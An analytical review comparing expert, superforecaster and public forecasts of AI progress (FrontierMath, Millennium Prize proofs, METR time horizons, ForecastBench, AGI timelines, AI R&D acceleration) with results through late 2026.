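The first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked for the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. About a quarter need the skills of a top undergraduate, half need graduate training, and the rest need a specialist in the right field. The question excluded a harder tier that Epoch AI, which runs the test, was still adding. Respondents saw that the best model had solved 19% of the problems by April 2025.

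Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events. The best score had risen from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A record score cannot fall, so the answer for 2030 will be at least 94% unless a model turns out to have trained on the problems.

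Comparing 75% with 94% understates the forecast error, because the last few problems are usually the hardest. In April 2025, the best model solved about one problem for every four it missed. The median expert expected a ratio of three solved to one missed by the end of 2030. The best model reached almost 16 to one by September 2026, more than four years earlier.

Todd made a related mistake. On a steady trend of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so scores rise slowly at first and then seem to jump. Todd forecast 97% for 2030 and 32% for an earlier date, which the article gives as the end of 2026. The survey did not ask about that date, so the 32% was probably for the end of 2025, in which case it was only eight points too low.

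### The Millennium Prize Problems

In the second survey, conducted in August and September 2025, panel members estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts disagreed widely.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3%–20% |
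| 2030 | 20% | 10%–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30%–81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. People with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. People with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also thought the other six needed deep new concepts, which AI had not shown it could produce.

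OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper. Two organisations that support the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof on 21 November.

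It is less clear when these proofs will settle the panel's question. For the answer to be "yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI. If there is no credible report by the deadline, the answer is "no".

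Many people with low forecasts assumed that the Clay Institute would have to award the prize first. That takes at least two years, and took more than seven for the one problem solved before 2026. But the rule mentions only a report, so the Forecasting Research Institute might accept an earlier statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute has commented on both proofs, in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) and *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute will not award the prize for a computer-checked proof until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it. With 17 million lines to understand and no paper, that could take years.

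The scores depend heavily on the question's wording. The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 will score very badly if the question resolves "yes" and very well if it resolves "no", although AI will have solved the same problems either way. Someone who gave a low forecast because of the two-year wait could be right about the question without having foreseen the proofs. The 2030 forecasts are a better test of views on AI, but that question could also resolve "no" if the Clay Institute took seven years again. Todd calls his own 7% forecast for 2027 "woefully off".

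### How long a task AI can do

Wave 8 of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The people timed are comparable to a new hire who knows little about the project.

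The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this forecast was on track.

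The experts' two medians imply an odd growth path. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December 2026 means one doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours in 2030 means one every two and a half to three years. The typical expert seems to have expected rapid growth for eight months and then a sharp slowdown, though perhaps no single panelist held exactly this view. Nothing in METR's data so far suggested such a slowdown. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder one, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

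Simple extrapolation suggests that the 80% horizon might reach eight hours well before 2028. If it has doubled every seven months since May, it will do so in about February 2027. If it has doubled every four months, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Mythos anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. The difference between a forecast of 3 hours and one of 3.5 is therefore unimportant, but the prediction of a sharp slowdown can still be tested.

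METR was also running out of hard tasks. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had added much longer and more open-ended tasks by 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

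### Artificial general intelligence and AI's impact by 2040

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Human performance is measured at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI.

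Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI but omits the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. The effect of this omission is easy to calculate from the experts' medians.

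| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This date is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of separate questions.

The very demanding definition helps explain why these dates may seem late for a panel that expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks by 2030. A system that outperformed top lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it could not do enough of a therapist's or a diplomat's work. The panel would also have to notice and agree that a system had met the definition, which could take time. Even so, the superforecasters' answer is far from the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, although that study used a different definition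 and mostly different people.

The experts and superforecasters also forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average probabilities were 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Both groups' forecasts had shifted toward higher levels since 2025.

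Most panelists (about 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts) thought AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The exception was people's ability to form meaningful relationships, which about two-thirds of the experts and the public, and half of the superforecasters, thought AI would worsen.

The institute's next two surveys were mostly about AI's effects on the world. Wave 9, in June, covered major risks. Wave 10, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth.

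### When AI would match the superforecasters

In Wave 5, published in February 2026, respondents predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench comparison. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the institute calling the superforecasters "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of those who expected an early date also thought an AI victory would mean little. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in 2024, on different questions, and it adjusts the scores for difficulty. It also tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them could eventually come out ahead by luck.

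In July 2026, prompted by the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its statistical comparison with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large in that direction would appear 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

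High p-values like these mean that the data show no clear difference between two forecasters, but one could still be slightly better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges wide margins of error and says that the adjustment for the 2024 forecasts gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

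ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates the first kind from regularly updated data, such as share prices. AI had matched the superforecasters on these by May. The second kind comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concerns one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on this second kind. The institute considered that result more significant because these questions are supposed to need more judgement.

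Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes this. It notes that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. The 2024 superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts in teams, which makes them more accurate. Finally, the AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier institute analysis found that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

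Good Judgment's objection about teamwork is strong, because ForecastBench compared AI systems that combine several models with people who were not using their best method. The company's evidence in favor of superforecasters is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. But forecasts of 100% and 92% differ by only 0.006 in Brier score when the event happens, and the central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year.

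Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. Its spring 2026 tournament included 173 AI systems and 297 scored questions. The main comparison was between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems.

| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals, per question |
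|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |

Zero would mean a tie. The professionals still led in spring 2026, but by too little to rule out luck. Good Judgment's reply quotes Metaculus as saying that its professionals had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin", which fits the seasons up to mid-2025 but not spring 2026. The Metaculus professionals are not necessarily superforecasters, and the questions are all short-term. Still, AI was close to strong human forecasters in 2026 by two different methods of comparison.

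The panel's question may still be open, because a statistical tie does not count as a win. If AI pulls ahead within the next year or so, the superforecasters' median of 2028 will have been the closest of the three, though still too late.

### Todd's scoring

Across the questions Todd considered, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though Todd thinks that most of what they said would happen within six months took six to 18. This counts against the panel, because Murphy and colleagues had contrasted the median expert's slower timeline with the leaders' claims.

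Two of five forecasts that Todd made as a panelist, on FrontierMath and the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. For the other three, on METR's horizon, AI use at work and AI companies' revenue, the results were within Todd's ranges or seemed likely to be. The revenue forecast may even turn out too high. Todd expected leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had reached $100 billion by July.

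This is an informal review by someone who chose which forecasts to discuss and scored their own along with everyone else's. Underestimates also show up first, as with the 2022 Olympiad question, because a forecast can't be proven too high until its deadline. The results for the end of 2025 do not have this problem, and AI was ahead of the typical forecast on those too.

Most forecasters expected generative AI to assist about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecasts were too low because they started from the survey's outdated figure of 2% rather than the revised 4.1%. They expected the share to double, but on the revised figures it grew by about 40%, so they may have overestimated the growth.

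The panel was wrong about how well AI would do mathematics, but most forecasters, including Todd, were right about the economy in the short run. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none.

### One surprise or many?

A good median forecast is too low half the time, so a single miss means little. Several misses in the same direction would mean more if the questions were unrelated, but these are closely related, as were the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament. A computer can usually check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right, so a model can be trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Anyone who underestimated how well this would work would have made forecasts that were too low for FrontierMath, the Millennium Prize Problems and METR's tasks.

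This explanation fits the forecasts of summer 2025 well. Todd says it was unclear at the time whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but it made the forecasts too low on several questions.

It works less well for spring 2026, when forecasters had seen another year of fast progress. The panelists were shown a 1.5-hour horizon in April. Doubling every seven months, roughly the trend since 2019, would bring it to 3.4 hours at the end of December. Doubling every four months, as in the more recent data, would bring it to 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, which matches the older trend even though the faster one had already lasted about two years.

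People closer to the measurements made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was already much too conservative, even though she had allowed for a faster trend.

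The first misses seem to come mostly from one shared surprise, and the later ones more from forecasters being slow to learn from it. This criticism applies to the typical forecast but not to everyone on the panel. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030.

The panel's forecasts about skills that a computer cannot easily check have barely been tested. In the second survey, the median expert predicted that in 2030 about half of the panel would still call AI's ability to generalise a serious limitation, that 55% would say the same of its ability to know what it doesn't know and to keep learning, and that only 30% would say so of shallow reasoning. METR's finding in November that models lag on judgement is consistent with these forecasts so far. The experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing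 trips in 2030, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. Driving depends on robotics, regulation and public trust as well as on AI, so the result will show whether the panel was too cautious about AI in general or mainly about mathematics and code.

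## The AI Digest and AI Impacts surveys

Two surveys from outside the institute help check its results because they reached very different people. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed volunteers who follow the subject closely and asked them about a single year. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to thousands of published AI researchers and asked mostly about events decades away.

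### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that AI Digest kept its survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of that group had five years or less.

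Half of the respondents thought unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% thought so by 2040. LEAP's median expert later gave 2050 for an easier milestone that excluded physical work.

| Question | Value shown at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
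| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

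The median forecasts were too high for SWE-Bench and public concern, and too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. The other two were almost exactly right.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it solved about a quarter of the problems, up from 2% for the previous best. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the two errors partly cancelled. Even so, the volunteers did well compared with LEAP's respondents, most of whose forecasts were below Todd's 32%, which is probably for the same date. Some of the difference may be because LEAP's respondents saw a best score of 19%, while many of AI Digest's saw OpenAI's own higher figure.

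Of these tests, RE-Bench comes closest to measuring AI research automation. METR built it from seven open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and scaled the scores so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's solution. On this scale, the volunteers expected AI to overtake the expert within a year, and it did. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports that by May an OpenAI model with 32 hours to work had passed the median human on five of the problems. Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't show that AI could take over the research, because these problems give quick, clear feedback, unlike research on a company's millions of lines of code. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the maximum possible, which suggests that not everyone had read the background.

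Epoch AI looked at the written explanations for the Cybench forecasts and found two likely mistakes. Some respondents said the test was hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because being good at hacking would bring scrutiny.

### Revenue and risk levels

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, at about half the real figure. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used an August figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting value accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

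*AI 2027* made a similar mistake, underestimating how much customers would pay for AI even though it predicted that AI would transform the world. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at about $65 billion.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, which includes the ability to self-improve. For help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the median was 30% for a rise from medium to high. All three rises happened. The Brier scores for these forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions is a small sample, and because OpenAI decides the ratings, respondents had to predict the company's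 behaviour as well as its models' abilities. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could resolve.

More than a third of the respondents to each numerical question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven questions in the table was 77%, so these respondents were overconfident about revenue but otherwise about as uncertain as they should have been.

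### Whether people with early dates did better

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. One group should therefore have forecast more accurately if AI progress in 2025 had clearly matched a fast or a slow view, but Epoch AI found no significant difference. On the five benchmarks, forecasts from the group with later dates scored 0.059 on average and those from the 2030 group scored −0.014, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

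One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. Someone with Erdil's timeline could forecast high test scores and still consider them weak evidence about whether AI can replace workers. A year of test results can't settle this disagreement, just as the near-term questions in the 2022 tournament did not separate forecasters who were worried about AI from those who weren't.

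Ajeya Cotra, who came third, underestimated revenue, as the group did. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports being much too low on revenue and somewhat too high on benchmarks, and calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the 2026 edition, which covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the gain in productivity from using AI. Most of the answers depend on the situation at the end of December. In the first edition, many people reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it has already grown by more than that. Tripling $30.4 billion gives $91 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that without xAI by July.

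### AI Impacts and the published researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly identical questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the last round, and AI Impacts released the results in 2026. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 participants.

In 2023 the organisers of the AI Impacts survey wrote to everyone they could find who had published in six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions tens of thousands of non-respondents in 2024, which suggests a response rate of around 7% or lower. The invitation offers $50 for about 15 minutes and describes the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI are not much more likely to accept. Only 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human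 machines. AI Digest's volunteers were probably much more interested in the subject.

Some bias remains because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply in 2023. Those who did reply expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents, so the forecast dates might have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

In its best-known question, AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, a capability it calls high-level machine intelligence. In another, it asks the same about every *occupation*. The dates below are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the dates from the 2016 survey as 45 years away for tasks and 120 years away for occupations.

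| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The organisers also assign people to the two versions of the question at random, so differences between respondents can't be the cause.

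Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate skills, many of which AI already has, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a teacher at work. People asked about occupations also consider particular jobs, including AI researcher, before they answer. Whatever the reason, anyone who quotes 2047 as the date researchers expect is choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

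### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varies how respondents give dates. Half get fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and estimate how many years it will take for an event to become that likely. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance that the event will have happened by then. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years version leads to later dates.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a typical person is asked when the chance will reach 50% and says in 20 years. A similar person is asked for the chance within 20 years and says 30%, perhaps because 20 years sounds soon. The analyst then has to work out the second person's 50% date. It is 39 years away if the chance is the same every year, or 28 years away if the yearly chance grows steadily from zero.

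The question's wording has moved the forecast date by between 8 and 19 years, and the analyst's choice of curve accounts for 11 of those years. Every date published from this survey depends on two steps, which Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. LEAP's pooled distribution needs the same two steps, but its experts state their own 50% values, so the curves matter less for the middle of the forecast.

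### Would automated research set off an explosion?

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that an argument about the feedback loop is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. Respondents choose among five bands, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%). A majority of the 299 people who answered in 2023 put the chance at about even or better, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

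That judgement is conditional, so someone could accept it and still believe that AI will not do nearly all research before 2100. It also concerns all technology, so someone who expected AI to improve itself rapidly while medicine and energy advanced more slowly could reasonably disagree with it.

The 2016 survey included a similar question with different deadlines. Assuming high-level machine intelligence exists, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years and an 80% chance within 30 years. Most respondents seem to have expected a large acceleration that would take years rather than months to arrive.

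### The forecast for an unsolved mathematics problem

In the December 2024 round, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

A 50% chance by 2054 still leaves some chance of a much earlier date, about 3% by September 2026 if the probability is spread evenly over the years. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but answered eight or nine months later, and LEAP's question also counted substantial help from AI.

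### Comparison with a scored panel

AI Digest's volunteers had the advantage of following the news closely. They saw o3's results within days and raised their forecasts, though by slightly too much. Following the news probably helps most with forecasts of a year or so, which depend heavily on the latest scores. But people who read the same newsletters tend to be wrong in the same direction, as the volunteers were about revenue.

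A large sample does little to reduce such shared errors. Sixteen times as many respondents make the random error in a median about four times smaller, but another thousand researchers would probably have given much the same date for the mathematics problem. The size of AI Impacts' survey is more useful for testing the effect of wording, because the organisers can split respondents at random between wordings and still have hundreds in each group. LEAP has far fewer experts and could detect only large effects that way. AI Impacts' test showed that asking about occupations instead of tasks can add 69 years to the forecast, which gives reason to suspect that LEAP's own dates would shift if its definitions did.

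The effect of incentives is harder to isolate. AI Impacts pays about $200 an hour, close to what LEAP's median expert earns, but the payment doesn't depend on how careful the answers are. AI Digest ranks its respondents on a leaderboard, and LEAP offers prizes for accuracy. LEAP's forecasts for mathematics were less wrong than AI Impacts', but AI Digest's FrontierMath forecast was better than most of LEAP's. The three groups answered at different times and saw different background figures, so these comparisons can't show how much the prizes helped. In Karger and co-workers' experiment with the public, which held the questions constant, paying for accuracy improved short-run forecasts. No comparable experiment exists for AI researchers forecasting the 2050s, and a prize paid that far in the future might not make them think much harder.

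## Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

AI Impacts asked researchers whether the argument for a feedback loop was broadly correct, but not how large the speed-up would be by a given date. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both in a small pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which METR published in August 2025. LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, asked about indirect signs such as hiring and company values. A year later METR estimated the pace of progress inside Anthropic, so the forecasts can now be compared with some evidence.

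### Six years of progress in two

The pilot's 18 participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area and three others had done machine-learning research. METR acknowledges that the experts are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

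The main question concerned *effective compute*, which combines computing power and improvements in algorithms in one number. Its growth from an old model to a new one is how many times the old model's computing power developers would need to match the new model using only the old algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. If the new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

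Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding test because growth compounds. If effective compute grew fourfold a year over those six years, it grew 4⁶ = 4,096-fold in total. Matching that in two years would require 64-fold growth each year, since 64² = 4,096.

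The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They saw more potential in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

METR also asked for forecasts that assumed AI had reached various levels of research ability. Assuming AI did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' stayed almost the same at 20.5%. METR concludes that finding out whether AI can compete on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

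That is true only if AI reaches this level. Suppose the superforecasters thought there was a 30% chance that it would. By the same arithmetic as for the 2023 study's cruxes, their forecast if AI fell short would be (8 − 0.3 × 18) / 0.7, or about 4%. The experts' forecast would stay near 20% unless they had thought AI was almost certain to reach this level, so the gap would widen from 12 points to about 16. Medians don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the gap should still widen.

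Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research problems that each take about a day, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027. One participant thought developers would end up training models for the test, even unintentionally. Another thought large accelerations depend on novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench hardly measures.

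The experts and superforecasters differed more when they assumed that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful. Those superforecasters must think that something other than a shortage of capable researchers limits the pace.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the experts' forecasts remained far higher.

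The forecasters' written reasons help explain this. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and thought physical barriers, technical barriers and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes.

The study had only eight experts, so one person could noticeably move their median. On several questions, participants' answers differed by a factor of about a thousand. METR also found signs that some participants understood the definitions differently. The study is better evidence of where the two groups disagree than of the exact probabilities.

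### Indirect signs in LEAP's fourth survey

LEAP had far more participants than the pilot. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts in the fourth survey.

| Indicator | Starting value | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 7% | 33% | – |
| Value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | about 7% | 7.8% |
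| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts | – |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test made up of programming contest problems, and its organisers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, the best model at the time, working without outside tools, solved 53% of the medium problems on its first try and none of the hard ones.

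LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the institute says the question can no longer resolve below that score.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the hard set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number of problems solved by at least one model by only two. The reader concluded that AI had improved less than the jump in the score suggests.

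The objection is right that the score is imprecise. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. If four equally good models tried independently, at least one would do so about half the time. A record score on small, changing sets of problems will therefore tend to overstate AI's ability. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because a model that solves only one problem in 15 in the long run would get five or more about 0.2% of the time.

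The other indicators are less directly related to AI research. Value per employee depends on what investors expect, so it can rise in a bubble and fall when interest rates go up. The median expert forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 7% a year, which is far from explosive, but the median expert also gave a 25% chance that value per employee would reach $21 million in 2026. Some panelists attributed high valuations to a bubble, and others to AI agents that would let companies earn more without hiring.

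Junior hiring is an even weaker sign. The junior share of hires was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, then fell to 7%. Some panelists thought AI would help keep it low, while others pointed to the wider economy. The share would also stay the same if AI cut the hiring of beginners and experienced staff equally. Superforecasters expected it to recover to 10% by 2040.

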